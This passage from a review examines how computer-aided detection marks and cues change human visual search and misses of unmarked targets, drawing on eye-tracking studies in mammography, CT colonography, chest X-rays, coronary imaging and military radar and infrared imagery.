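People can rely on the aid before they have seen what it marks. In a 2019 test of a safety-net effect, Du-Crow and colleagues had 52 non-experts search artificial images for clusters of calcium specks. Each person searched 100 images without an aid and 100 with marks that appeared after a first search. The researchers tracked the eye movements of 48 participants.

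Most people probably covered less of the image during the first search when they knew that marks would follow. The drop in coverage had a t statistic of 5.48, which implies that its average was about 0.8 times its standard deviation across people. People could not yet know whether the aid would mark anything on that image, so the drop must come from their general expectation of help.

Once the marks had appeared, people did much better on the marked clusters than on the same clusters without an aid. Their performance on the unmarked clusters did not differ reliably between the two conditions. The less thorough first search may have done no harm, people may have made up for it when they looked at the image again, or the experiment may have been too small to detect the harm. The difference was about 0.1 times its standard deviation, and with 52 people, the data are compatible with a true difference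 of up to 0.4 standard deviations. If the aid left only four of 40 clusters unmarked, as in the group's 2020 experiment, one extra miss would lower a person's score on those clusters by 25 percentage points.

The drop in coverage can also make an aid look more useful than it is, because researchers often estimate its benefit by comparing a reader's answers before and after the marks appear. Suppose a reader would find 70 percent of the clusters without an aid, 65 percent in a first search when she expects one, and 78 percent after seeing the marks. The usual comparison would give a benefit of 13 percentage points, but the real benefit would be 8. Du-Crow and colleagues conclude that studies of aids should account for this.

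### What a faster "absent" answer can mean

Like Moher and colleagues, Kunar and Watson recorded response times and errors but not eye movements. If people answer "absent" half a second sooner when an aid marks nothing, there are at least three possible reasons:

- They looked at fewer places. Two fewer fixations of 250 milliseconds would account for the difference.
- They looked at the same places but rejected each one more quickly. Twelve fixations that were each about 40 milliseconds shorter would have the same effect.
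- They were readier to say "absent". They may have looked at the same places for as long and then skipped the last half second of hesitating or checking a doubtful spot again.

A gaze record could distinguish between these explanations fairly well. Searching fewer places would lower coverage, and rejecting items more quickly would shorten the dwell time on each one. Greater readiness to say "absent" would show up mostly as fewer return visits at the end of the search and more misses of targets that people had looked at. More than one explanation can be true at once. In *Why do we miss rare targets?*, Rich, Kunar and colleagues (2008) found that in ordinary searches people made fewer eye movements and more often failed to fixate the target when targets were rare than when they were common. Kunar and colleagues cite these results as evidence of early quitting. A target is also less likely when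 an aid marks nothing, so its silence may well reduce coverage too, but this is an inference from searches without an aid.

The experiments by Du-Crow and colleagues recorded gaze but do not settle how people search when the aid marks nothing. In their 2019 work, coverage dropped before the aid had responded. In their 2020 experiments, when people asked the aid about a place and it showed no mark, they almost never reported that place, but they may have already thought many of the places they asked about were normal.

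People also spent less time on images with a low score, which is much like the aid marking nothing on the image, but Du-Crow and colleagues report coverage only as an average over images of all scores. Longer searches of high-scoring images could easily hide a drop in coverage on low-scoring ones. In the 2012 letter searches, most displays probably had at least one marked letter, so the gaze data mainly describe searches with marks.

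A better test would show people the same images with an aid that marks nothing and with no aid, and compare coverage, dwell times and return visits. To find out whether the lack of marks increases misses, researchers would need many targets that the aid had failed to mark, and these are rare because aids are designed to mark most targets. The example at the start has only ten in 1,000 images. But it also has 720 unmarked images without a target, and each would show how much people searched before they answered "absent".

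## Clinicians' gaze when reading with real software aids

Most of the experiments with marks tested students or online volunteers, and the experimenters decided where the marks went. Clinicians have years of practice and know where disease tends to develop, and working software makes its own mistakes. The drop in detection when a target is unmarked, which reached 20 to 25 percentage points in some letter searches, could therefore be smaller or larger for clinicians.

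### Polyps in a moving view of the colon

In CT colonography, software turns an abdominal scan into a fly-through view of the colon, which the reader searches for polyps, growths on the wall that can become cancerous. For *The effect of computer-aided detection markers on visual search and reader performance*, Helbren, Fanshawe and colleagues (2015) made two videos of each of 15 fly-throughs, one with a CAD mark and one without. Each fly-through contained one polyp. Forty-two readers, 17 of them experienced, watched the videos while an infrared device tracked their eyes. A polyp moves across the screen as the view advances, so the eyes follow it instead of resting on it, and the researchers timed the first such pursuit.

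Readers first looked at the polyp after a median of 0.58 seconds without marks and 0.48 seconds with them. They identified 74 percent of the polyps without marks and 87 percent with them, so the marks halved the misses. Inexperienced readers also looked at the marks for longer.

The trade article *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (AuntMinnieEurope, 2015) makes the gain look much larger in one place, where it gives the detection rate without CAD as 47 percent. Elsewhere it gives 74 percent, as the paper does, so 47 is probably a slip. The article also opens by stating that CAD made readers spend more time interpreting scans, but the hazard ratios it reports show that they clicked on polyps sooner. The ratio was 1.35, which means that at any moment a reader who had not yet clicked was about a third more likely to do so with the mark.

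A head start of a tenth of a second probably does not explain a 13-point gain. In the earlier study of virtual flights, most misses were recognition errors, in which readers looked at a polyp but did not recognise it. A mark could prevent such errors by prompting the reader to reconsider a bump. But every video contained a polyp, so a reader who clicked on whatever had a mark would also have scored well. We therefore cannot tell from the detection rate alone whether readers recognised polyps better or just clicked more readily.

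Each flight had only one polyp, so the study also could not test whether readers looking at a mark would overlook a second, unmarked polyp, which is the most important case for unmarked targets. Helbren and colleagues warn that readers might neglect the unmarked surface of the colon, but they infer this from how the marks drew readers' eyes. Steve Halligan, the study's senior researcher, told AuntMinnieEurope that he sees the data as a reason to be vigilant, not to stop using CAD. He suggests that experienced readers were less distracted because they know the software misses polyps and so keep scanning the whole surface.

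### Mammograms with AI support

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, measured how much of the image readers looked at. Twelve breast screening radiologists, with a median of 12 years of experience, read 150 mammography examinations, half of which contained a cancer, with and without a commercial AI system. The system gives suspicious regions a score from 1 to 100 and, according to Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes*, marks calcifications with diamonds and soft-tissue lesions with circles.

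| Measure | Without AI | With AI | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.93 | 0.97 | < 0.001 |
| Cancers found | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Normal examinations judged normal | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Breast area covered | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Fixation time on the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Time to first fixation on the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |

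The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With AI, the radiologists distinguished cancers from normal cases better and took about as long. They looked at about a seventh less of the breast and looked longer at the lesions, which Gommers and colleagues call a more efficient search.

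The absolute coverage looks surprisingly low. Non-experts who searched artificial breast textures for calcium specks covered about 65 percent of the image, and both studies used discs with a radius of 2.5° to measure coverage. A screening examination normally has four images, two of each breast, which spreads the search over a larger area, but the difference may also come from how each study displayed and measured the images.

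The marks did not bring readers' eyes to the lesion sooner, unlike in the colon videos. Radiologists could choose when to turn the region markers on, and they usually looked over more of the breast first, then concentrated on the marked regions. So the marks often did not prompt their first look at a lesion. Radiologists also spent less time on examinations that the software rated as low risk, much as non-experts did with low-scoring textures, which suggests that professionals also search less when an aid finds little.

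### Could the study have detected a loss on unmarked cancers?

Lower coverage would matter most for cancers that the AI missed, but these have little effect on the overall detection rate. Suppose the software missed eight of the 75 cancers, and the radiologists found 60 percent of those eight on their own. If the chance of finding them fell in proportion to coverage, it would drop to about 51 percent. That nine-point loss would lower the overall detection rate by only one point, and a small gain on the other 67 cancers would hide it.

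A separate analysis of the eight cancers would probably miss the loss as well. A difference of 5.5 points over all 75 cancers gave a P-value of 0.06. With about a ninth as many cancers, the uncertainty would be roughly three times as large, so the difference would have to be about 17 points to reach even that P-value. The average radiologist gained more than she lost, but the study was too small to show whether the smaller coverage was safe.

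Another problem is that cancer is rare among screened women. *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026) reports that the Dutch programme found cancer in 0.72 percent of the women it screened in 2024. Radiologists may rely more on the absence of marks when they know that nearly all unmarked examinations are normal. The thesis also estimates that about one in four breast cancers is missed at screening, so the cancers that are hard for both radiologists and software are not a small group.

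### Readings of cancers that the software missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, chose cases so that many of the software's answers were wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion when one's own judgement would have been better. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years of experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later, they read the same cases with a commercial system from Lunit. The software missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked 14 of the 20 normal cases.

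The median reader found 71 percent of the 14 missed cancers in the first round and 39 percent in the second. This loss was larger than in most of the laboratory experiments, and it occurred in experienced professionals using a real product. But on the normal cases that the software had marked, the share that readers judged correctly rose from 21 to 39 percent.

In the second round, readers recalled fewer cancers and fewer normal cases, so they may have become more reluctant to recall anybody. Recalls of normal cases fell from 79 to 61 percent, which corresponds to readers demanding about half a standard deviation more evidence. The same shift would lower detection of the missed cancers from 71 to about 51 percent, leaving 12 points of the drop unexplained. A group that read the cases twice without AI would have shown how much readers change between rounds anyway.

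Low scores on the marks could also have caused part of the shift. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three false AI marks, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked a false finding on it without AI, and two did with AI. The readers may have taken the scores of 35 as reassurance.

Gaze changed very little by comparison. On the cancers that the software missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it, a difference of about one fixation in a 30-second reading. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as concluding that reduced search effort led to undetected lesions. The fixation rate can't support this conclusion because it doesn't show whether readers looked at the cancer. Both rates are also well below the usual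 three fixations per second. At about 0.56 seconds each, the fixations fill only a quarter of the reading time, so the researchers probably counted only long fixations or only those in certain regions.

Fixations also became slightly shorter, 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Taib and colleagues report this for the normal cases with false marks, as does Hall, but AuntMinnie reports it for the missed cancers. The difference is so small that this disagreement matters little.

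These results don't contradict the gain in the Dutch study. If its software missed eight of the 75 cancers and the radiologists' detection of those eight fell by 32 points, the overall rate would drop by 3.4 points. A gain of about ten points on the other 67 cancers would still produce the overall rise of 5.5 points. In the test set of Taib and colleagues, the software missed a much higher share of cancers, 35 percent, so the study can show how readers respond to a miss but not how often that response would harm women in screening. Hall also reports two limitations, that the readers had little experience with AI and that the software came from a single company.

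### When one radiologist followed the boxes

In chest X-rays, marks increased coverage. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 images, 120 of which showed a single nodule or mass. The researchers simulated the aid by putting a box on 96 of the lesions, leaving 12 images without any box, and putting a box in the wrong place on another 12. They told the radiologists that the boxes came from an AI with 80 percent sensitivity and specificity.

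When the box was on the lesion, the radiologists first looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner than they did without a box, and they took 4.9 seconds longer to read the image. They also covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. But they always read the images with boxes first and without boxes at least two weeks later, so some of the extra time may be because the images were new to them. The eye tracker also lost more data from two of the radiologists in the later session, which would lower their measured coverage without boxes. The third had nearly complete recordings in both sessions and still covered more with boxes, so missing data cannot fully explain the difference in coverage.

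The readers differed greatly, which the average does not show. The counts below are calculated from each reader's reported percentages. The first number is without boxes and the second is with boxes.

| Measure | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked lesions found, of 96 | 67, 80 | 79, 95 | 61, 82 |
| Unmarked lesions found, of 24 | 14, 17 | 16, 2 | 11, 13 |
| Median coverage, marked lesions | 68%, 86% | 47%, 53% | 62%, 74% |
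| Median reading time, marked lesions | 10.2 s, 14.6 s | 4.4 s, 5.2 s | 8.6 s, 13.2 s |

Radiologists 1 and 3 found slightly more of the unmarked lesions with the boxes than without them, but radiologist 2 found 14 fewer. With the aid, radiologist 2 found two of the 12 lesions on images without a box and none of the 12 on images with a misplaced box. Without it, this reader found eight in each group. Radiologist 2's overall sensitivity still rose from 79 to 81 percent with the aid, because the boxes also led to 16 more detections of marked lesions, so the harm was not visible in overall sensitivity alone.

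The study had three readers, so it can't show how common such a reader is. It does show that lung coverage is a poor warning sign, since Radiologist 2 looked at slightly more of the lungs when boxes were shown, on the images where the researchers compared gaze. They did not compare gaze on the unmarked lesions, so it is unclear whether this radiologist stopped searching before reaching them or looked at them and trusted the software.

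### Software that measures coronary arteries

Some aids do part of the reading instead of marking suspicious spots. Optical coherence tomography uses light from a probe inside a coronary artery to produce detailed images of the artery wall. Cardiologists use these images to help choose and check a stent, the mesh tube that holds the artery open. *Does artificial intelligence enhance physician interpretation of optical coherence tomography* (2023) compared an older display program with its successor, which uses AI to outline calcium and the outer layer of the artery.

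Ten interventional cardiologists and eight fellows in training each judged 18 still images, nine from each program. They estimated the extent of calcium, chose a stent size, or looked for faults in a placed stent. With the new program, they first looked at the relevant area after 0.9 seconds instead of 1.6, and finished in 10.2 seconds instead of 12.6. They spent 58 percent of the time looking at the relevant area, up from 41 percent. By a rough calculation from these averages, the time they spent looking elsewhere fell from about 7.4 to 4.3 seconds, a larger drop than the 2.4 seconds saved overall.

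The readers were 74 percent accurate with the new program and 71 percent accurate with the old one. Each figure is uncertain by about seven points either way, so the study could have missed a modest gain or loss. The new program also has a simpler layout, and the researchers drew the relevant areas separately for each program, so the faster readings may have little to do with AI. Abbott, which makes the software, funded the study, and three of the four authors had received fees from the company.

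The difference between the physicians is more relevant to unmarked targets. The six who had performed at least 50 of these examinations answered 87 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 58 percent for the others. They were also faster with both programs and, judging by maps of their gaze, concentrated on fewer areas, apparently because they had learned which parts of the display they could ignore.

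### Low coverage as skill or as neglect

A radiologist can safely skip part of an image for several reasons. She may know that cancers seldom develop there, or have noticed at first glance that the tissue looks normal. She may see enough of it in her peripheral vision, and her useful field of view may be larger than the disc the researcher assumes. In the lung CT study, radiologists fixated many more of the nodules than expected from their low coverage. Coverage would be equally low for a tired reader who stopped early, or for one who trusted the software and looked only at its marks.

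Experience does not always narrow the search. *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy*, a review of 19 studies, reports that more experienced endoscopists looked more at the edges of the screen and of the bowel during colonoscopy, and that people who did so found more lesions. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* (Ishibashi, Okusa and colleagues, 2025) also reports that endoscopists who watch the screen edges longer detect more adenomas, the polyps that can turn into cancer. A polyp may appear only briefly at the edge, so endoscopists have good reason to look there.

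Low coverage is not evidence of skill, even when the reader finds many targets. Without boxes, Radiologist 2 covered the least of the lungs and found the most lesions, but also reported a lesion in 37 percent of the normal images, compared with 3 to 5 percent for the other two radiologists. Radiologist 2's d' was about 1.2, compared with about 2.1 for the other two.

It would be more informative to ask what was in the places that the reader skipped. If u is the share of the searchable area that she did not cover, and t is the share of targets that lay there, the ratio

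t / u

is about 1 when she skips places at random and below 1 when she tends to skip the empty ones. In the lung CT study, u was 74 percent and t about 25 percent, which gives a ratio of about 0.34. To apply this to an aid, a researcher would calculate the ratio for the same unmarked targets with and without it. Marked targets have to stay out of the calculation, because the marks attract the eyes to them and would make the reader's choices look better than they are.

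Suppose the analyst leaves 60 percent of her aerial images uncovered when she works alone, and 15 percent of the vehicles lie there, for a ratio of 0.25. With the software, she leaves 70 percent uncovered. If 18 percent of the unmarked vehicles lie in the uncovered parts, the ratio barely changes, to about 0.26, and the areas she has stopped searching are mostly empty. If 45 percent do, the ratio rises to 0.64, and she has stopped looking in places where she used to find vehicles.

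The ratio does not show what happens to targets that the clinician looks at and rejects. Finding that out requires sorting the misses by type. *Identifying key mechanisms leading to visual recognition errors for missed colorectal polyps* uses only two classes: gaze errors, which correspond to search errors, and cognitive errors, which combine recognition and decision errors. If an aid adds mainly gaze errors on unmarked targets, readers have neglected the places without marks. If it adds mainly cognitive errors, readers still look there but need more evidence before they report a target, so advice to search more widely would not help them.

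Taib and colleagues could make this comparison with the cases they already have. With ten readers and 14 missed cancers, each round has 140 readings. If the average reader's detection rate fell as much as the median reader's, about 45 more of those readings ended in a miss with the AI than without it. Sorting the misses in both rounds by whether the reader had looked at the cancer would show which kind of error had increased.

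## Target cueing in military sensor and aerial imagery

Radiologists know which organ to search and roughly where disease tends to develop in it. Someone looking for a missile launcher through an infrared camera knows much less about where to look, because the launcher could be almost anywhere in the terrain. The searcher may also have little time. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) notes that a mobile launcher can drive away within three to five minutes of firing, and that there was no evidence that American forces destroyed even one of Iraq's mobile Scud launchers in the Gulf War, although much of the ground was open and barren.

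Soldiers, aircrew and imagery analysts search several kinds of image. Infrared images show differences in heat. Synthetic aperture radar images are made from echoes that an aircraft collects as it flies past, and metal objects appear in them as bright spots with little recognisable shape. At about four feet per pixel, a 43-foot launcher is a streak of roughly ten pixels. An automatic target cuer is software that marks places in an image that may hold a target, and an automatic target recogniser also suggests what the target is. See and colleagues expected such software to assist people for some time before replacing them, because with looser settings it often marks far too many things that are not targets.

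### Clutter and dwell time in searches without cues

Birkmire, Karsh and colleagues (1993), in *Eye Movements in Search and Target Acquisition*, recorded the eye movements of 33 aviators, tank crew members and infantry soldiers as they searched without cues. The participants viewed 90 computer-generated scenes that imitated infrared images, each with zero to three targets. The researchers measured clutter, both across the whole scene and locally, by how much the brightness varied and how likely edges were. They then tested whether clutter, range, and the number, size and complexity of the targets predicted people's fixations and how long these lasted. Birkmire, Barnette and colleagues (1992), in *Target Acquisition in Cluttered Environments*, had related the same clutter measures to search times and detection rates.

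Clutter seems to attract the eyes. *Modeling human search and target acquisition performance* (Rotman, Kowalczyk and George, 1994) reports a strong correlation between where people fixated and where clutter was high. An analyst may therefore look fairly often at trees that hide a vehicle. But clutter also makes the vehicle harder to recognise, so she may need to look several times before she sees it.

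In *A Search for Understanding*, Nicoll and Hsu (1995) analysed such repeated looks in an army experiment. Twelve or 13 trained observers searched 11 simulated infrared images while an eye tracker recorded their gaze 30 times a second. Nicoll and Hsu drew a box around each target and counted a visit whenever the gaze stayed inside it for at least a sixth of a second. In 25 of the 139 searches (18 percent), the observer did not report the target. The true miss rate was probably higher, because the analysis included only targets that at least five observers had reported.

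About two thirds of the observers who found a target did so on their first visit to it. The others looked at it, moved on and came back. If every search had ended after the first visit, about a third of these hits would have been misses. Under the 1978 rule, they would have counted as recognition or decision errors, although another look would have been enough. Observers also kept returning to targets they had already reported, which left less time to search the rest of the image.

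The US Army's standard model of search at the time was simpler. It gave the chance that an observer has found a target after t seconds as

P(t) = P∞ (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where P∞ is the share of observers who will ever find the target and τ is often set to 3.4/P∞ seconds. For a target that 80 percent of observers eventually find, τ is 4.25 seconds, and the model predicts that 55 percent will have found it after five seconds and 72 percent after ten. It treats all search time alike, wherever the observer is looking.

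In the model that Nicoll and Hsu tested, detection depends instead on dwell time on the target:

P = 1 − e^(−αT)

Here T is the total dwell time on the target and α is the rate at which looking leads to detection. Each target and target-like object attracts the eyes at its own rate, so the more one object attracts them, the less time is left for the others.

This gives a simple account of how cues could lead observers to miss unmarked targets. If an observer must look at a vehicle for one second on average to recognise it, α is 1 per second. If she searches an image for ten seconds and looks at an unmarked vehicle for 10 percent of that time, she has about a 63 percent chance of finding it. If boxes elsewhere halve her time on the vehicle, her chance falls to about 39 percent for the same total search time. In the 2012 letter searches, observers likewise missed many more unmarked Ts, with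 no change in search time.

The model fitted the detection times in these images fairly well, but it did not predict well how long observers took to first look at a target. A cue probably changes that time most, and the experiment had no cues, so the model remains untested on cued images.

### Four boxes on every radar image

In 1997, See and colleagues reviewed several experiments that had tested cues on military images. In a 1986 radar simulation by Jauer and others, people designated the right target 67 percent of the time without marks. When the software marked the target, they were right 93 percent of the time with no false marks, 90 percent with one false mark per image and 67 percent with three. In a 1980 study by Fulkerson, the software always marked the target and added one, four or eight false marks. People did better with one false mark than with no marks at all, although their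 results with one and four false marks did not differ reliably. They found more than four false marks distracting but felt uneasy when there were too few.

See and colleagues concluded from studies like these that cues help if the software marks at least 70 percent of targets and makes no more than about four false marks per image. This provides little evidence about unmarked targets, since Fulkerson's study, for example, had none.

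See and colleagues then tested cues on real radar images. During flight tests in Florida, a modified F-15 radar had recorded three vehicles: a Scud launcher, a truck that observers might confuse with it, and a smaller communications van. The vehicles stood on open ground, along a line of trees, or among scattered bushes and pines, which was the most cluttered site. Software ranked the suspicious spots in each image, and the researchers drew white boxes around the top four. Twelve volunteers from an air force base, none with operational radar experience, each searched 180 images with the boxes and the same 180 without them. Every image contained the launcher, and the volunteers had to click on it and rate their confidence from 1 to 6.

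In a third of the images, no box was on a vehicle. In another third, the launcher and the truck had boxes, and in the rest all three vehicles did. Overall, only one box in six was on the launcher.

| Measure | No boxes | Boxes, all images | No vehicle boxed | Launcher and truck boxed | All three boxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers found, all sites | 79% | 79% | 71% | 80% | 88% |
| Open ground | 95% | 94% | 100% | 95% | 86% |
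| Line of trees | 80% | 83% | 61% | 91% | 96% |
| Bushes and pines | 63% | 62% | 51% | 53% | 82% |
| Time to find the launcher | 5.4 s | 5.5 s | 8.3 s | 5.0 s | 4.2 s |
| Confidence (1 to 6) | 4.1 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

See and colleagues conclude that people do worse when every cue is false than when they have no aid at all. People scored 71 percent with only false cues and 79 percent with no aid, a statistically reliable difference. But the 79 percent is an average over all 180 images, while the 71 percent comes from the 60 images in which the software's top four spots included no vehicle. People probably found those images harder too. A fair test would compare the 71 percent with the score on the same 60 images without boxes. The volunteers did search those images without boxes, but the analysis uses only the overall average.

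Another result suggests that much of the difference came from the images. At each of the three sites, scores with and without boxes were within three points of each other. If false boxes had lowered performance and good boxes had raised it, the two effects would have had to cancel almost exactly at every site. A simpler explanation is that the boxes hardly changed accuracy and the three sets of images differed in difficulty. False boxes may still have done harm, as misplaced marks did in many laboratory searches, but these figures are weak evidence of it.

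The confidence results do not have this problem, because they come from the same images with and without boxes. Among the bushes and pines, average confidence rose from 3.1 to 3.8 with boxes, while the share of launchers found went from 63 to 62 percent. See and colleagues consider the rise a benefit, because they prefer a confident operator to a hesitant one who performs equally well. But if, for example, a crew fires only when its confidence is at least 4, boxes that raise confidence without improving accuracy will make it fire at the wrong object more often.

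The boxes may also have worked as a group. See and colleagues had told the volunteers that three bright spots close together were the best sign of the launcher, and the boxes formed such a cluster when all three vehicles had them. This might explain why people did better with three vehicles boxed than with two, although the launcher had a box in both cases. See and colleagues suggest instead that people trust a cuer more when its false marks are on vehicles and not on bushes.

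The experiment did not record gaze, so it can't show whether people who missed an unboxed launcher had looked at it. It also can't show how professionals would respond to a modern detector, because experienced imagery analysts may have learned which bright spots to ignore, and 1990s software probably made different mistakes from current software. Repeating the experiment with an eye tracker and experienced analysts would be fairly easy, since observers already see every image with and without boxes.

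### Easy scenes and hard scenes

Cues seem to help more when the target is hard to find. Maltz and Shinar (2003) varied task difficulty and cue reliability, and found that cues generally helped in hard scenes and reduced performance in easy ones. They also proposed two measures of how people use cues, one that uses timing to describe how a search unfolds and another that estimates how much a person relies on the cue. Both are indirect measures of attention based on people's answers and times, so they cannot show where people looked.

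Response times in the radar study show a similar pattern. On open ground, people took 3.2 seconds to find the launcher without boxes and 4.3 seconds with them, and were no more accurate with the boxes. Among the bushes and pines, they took 8.4 seconds without boxes and 7.6 seconds with them. The effect of the boxes on response time differed reliably between the sites.

Four extra fixations take about a second, and there were four boxes. On open ground, people probably saw the launcher almost at once but still checked the boxes. In a cluttered scene, they would have had to check many spots anyway, so the boxes added little work and sometimes saved some. If this is right, an aid should show fewer marks, or none, when the target is easy to see. The software would then have to judge how hard the scene is for a person to search, which may differ from how hard it is for the software.

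### Cues that point a few degrees wrong

A cue can also be near the target without being on it. This often happens with displays that place symbols over the real world, because errors in the sensor, software or display fit can shift the symbols. In *Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues*, Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues (2024) tested how far a cue can be from the target before it stops helping.

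Thirty soldiers looked through a simulated infrared sensor for the one person holding a rifle among a row of unarmed people. The row spanned 60° around the soldier, who turned the sensor with hand grips. The sensor showed 8° at a time, or 2.7° when zoomed in. The people stood between 0.5 and 20 metres apart at a close, intermediate or distant range. Some scenes had no cue. In the others, a marker appeared exactly at the target or 1°, 3° or 5° to the side of it. Each soldier completed 150 scenes, with up to 60 seconds for each. The analysis left out one soldier because of very low accuracy.

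| Cue | Time saved, close range | Time saved, intermediate range | Time saved, distant range | Targets found, distant range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 70.6% |
| Exact | 4.5 s | 14.0 s | 21.2 s | 99.3% |
| 1° off | 4.3 s | 13.4 s | 18.1 s | 98.6% |
| 3° off | 3.9 s | 11.9 s | 13.4 s | 94.9% |
| 5° off | 4.2 s | 10.6 s | 12.9 s | 94.5% |

Even the worst cue saved a lot of time. At the distant range, soldiers could find the target only by zooming in, so a full sweep of the row took about 22 narrow views. A cue known to be at most 5° off reduces this to about four views, and an exact cue to one. Unlike the radar boxes, these cues also saved time in the easiest scenes, probably because the soldiers first had to turn the sensor towards the target, whereas the radar images were on the screen all at once.

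At the distant range, soldiers found 93 percent of the uncued targets when people stood 20 metres apart but only 39 percent when they stood half a metre apart. Dense scenes also made inaccurate cues less useful. Exact cues and cues with a 1° error saved more time in dense scenes than in sparse ones, but cues with larger errors did not reliably do so. In a dense row, a marker that was 5° off had many people around it and was often closer to an unarmed person than to the target.

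Graybeal and colleagues measured times and accuracy, so they could only infer how soldiers searched around a misplaced marker. Of the 127 errors, 105 came from running out of time. Soldiers who designated somebody were right at least 98.7 percent of the time at every range, so they rarely accepted an unarmed person just because a marker was nearby. They seem to have started looking near the marker but still decided for themselves who was armed.

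Two features of this task made it easier for soldiers to cope with imperfect cues. Every scene contained exactly one target, so soldiers knew to keep looking if the marked person was unarmed. The marker was also never more than 5° from the target, whereas a real detector may mark a tree 30° away or nothing at all. The results therefore show how precisely a system must mark the targets it detects, but they don't cover targets it misses.

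A log of where the sensor pointed could have served as a coarse gaze record, showing without an eye tracker which parts of the row a soldier had searched and whether a cue kept him away from the rest. When a soldier zooms in, his gaze must fall within a strip 2.7° wide, which is narrower than the discs used in many coverage studies.

### Cues that point to the wrong object

Soldiers in that experiment rarely accepted the wrong person, but people do not always check cues so carefully. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 56 participants searched a room containing 48 objects for a target they had just seen. Some searched without help, and others wore an augmented-reality headset that added computer-generated cues, which were sometimes wrong, to their view of the room. Warden's doctoral dissertation, *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*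 (2024), cites this experiment among the evidence that people tend to follow wrong cues, especially realistic-looking ones.

Warden uses a simple model of search time that helps to show what is at stake. If people check objects one by one and stop when they find the target, the average search time is

a + tN/2

where N is the number of objects, t is the time to check one of them, and a is the time to respond. A cue that is always right reduces this to a + t. With 48 objects, a quarter of a second per object and one second to respond, a search takes 7 seconds without a cue and 1.25 seconds with a correct one. A wrong cue adds only the quarter of a second it takes to check one more object.

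If the cue is right 80 percent of the time, someone who checks it and keeps searching when it is wrong takes about 2.5 seconds on average. Someone who accepts every cue is about 1.5 seconds faster but picks the wrong object one time in five. Checking seems worth the extra time, especially when the wrong object is a friendly vehicle. But most checks only confirm that the cue was right, and people may gradually stop checking, much as searchers answer "absent" sooner after a long run of empty images.

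The dissertation reports three new experiments on a wide desktop display, in an augmented-reality headset and in virtual reality. Cues improved search in all three, but people again followed incorrect ones. Warden also tested two cues at once, one showing the target's general direction and the other its exact location. The pair helped most in the headset, where the narrow field of view meant that people often had to turn to see the marked object. Using both cues also made people slightly more likely to follow a wrong one. *Enhancing Visual Search in Large Naturalistic Environments with Augmented Reality Cueing* (2025), a conference paper, continued this work with wide natural scenes in which targets could be inside or outside the immediate field of view.

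### Important targets without a cue

A soldier who follows a cue to a tank may miss something more dangerous. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) studied this in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, with eight civilian and eight military participants. Participants stood in a room-sized display showing 270° of hilly terrain around them and looked for tanks, soldiers and land mines while monitoring a second task. For half of the targets, an arrow pointed toward the target and became an aiming mark once the target came into view. Some scenes also contained an uncued nuclear device, which participants did not expect but knew to report before anything else.

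The cues helped people find the ordinary targets, but people were less likely to notice the nuclear device when they had a cue. Yeh and colleagues describe this as cognitive tunnelling, in which attention stays on the cue at the expense of the surroundings. The effect was smaller when the symbols were fixed to places in the scene than when they moved with the head and stayed at the centre of the view.

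People also found more of the expected targets than the unexpected ones, whatever their priority, so even clear instructions about the nuclear device did not make up for its rarity. This resembles the low-prevalence effect, except that the rare target was also the most important one.

Yeh and colleagues infer the tunnelling from which targets people reported, but the misses could have another cause. Without a cue, a person looks through about half of the terrain, on average, before she finds the tank, so she has about an even chance of coming across the device on the way. With a cue, she turns straight to the tank and sees much less of the terrain. If she stops searching once she has reported the tank, she will miss the device more often even without tunnelling. Gaze records could distinguish the two explanations, because tunnelling would also make people miss devices they had looked at.

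The two explanations lead to different remedies. If the symbols hold people's attention, a designer could make them less prominent or fix them to the scene. If people stop too soon, a less prominent arrow would not help, but requiring them to search the rest of the scene after reporting a marked target might. *Head-Up vs. Head-Down* (Yeh, Wickens and colleagues, 2001) examined related questions by comparing a helmet-mounted display with a hand-held one while varying cue precision and clutter.

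Warden repeated the basic test in all three of her experiments by adding a less expected, high-priority target that was never cued. The cues produced only a trend towards missing this target. The harm to uncued targets is therefore less certain in these searches than the benefit for cued ones, and it may depend on the display. The harm is also harder to measure, because a target must be rare to stay unexpected. If each of 50 participants encounters it twice, once with a cue to another target and once without, each condition has only 50 chances to detect it, and a drop from 80 to 65 percent would mean only about eight more misses.

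## Showing searchers which regions they have not inspected

An eye tracker could help in a different way from a cue, by showing searchers which parts of the image they have not yet looked at. For example, software could shade every part of an aerial image that the analyst has not yet viewed. If the trees near the lower edge are still shaded when she is about to close the image, she can look there before she answers.

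Software that marks the regions a searcher has not inspected does not have to recognize vehicles, so it has no detector that could miss one. It also works the same way whether vehicles appear in half of the images or in one of a thousand. Peltier and Becker hoped it could replace feedback about misses, which people seldom get when targets are rare. A searcher who sees how much she has left uninspected might search longer even if she never learns that she missed anything.

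The idea depends on people not knowing where they have looked, and on their recognising targets once they look in the right place.

### What people know about their own eye movements

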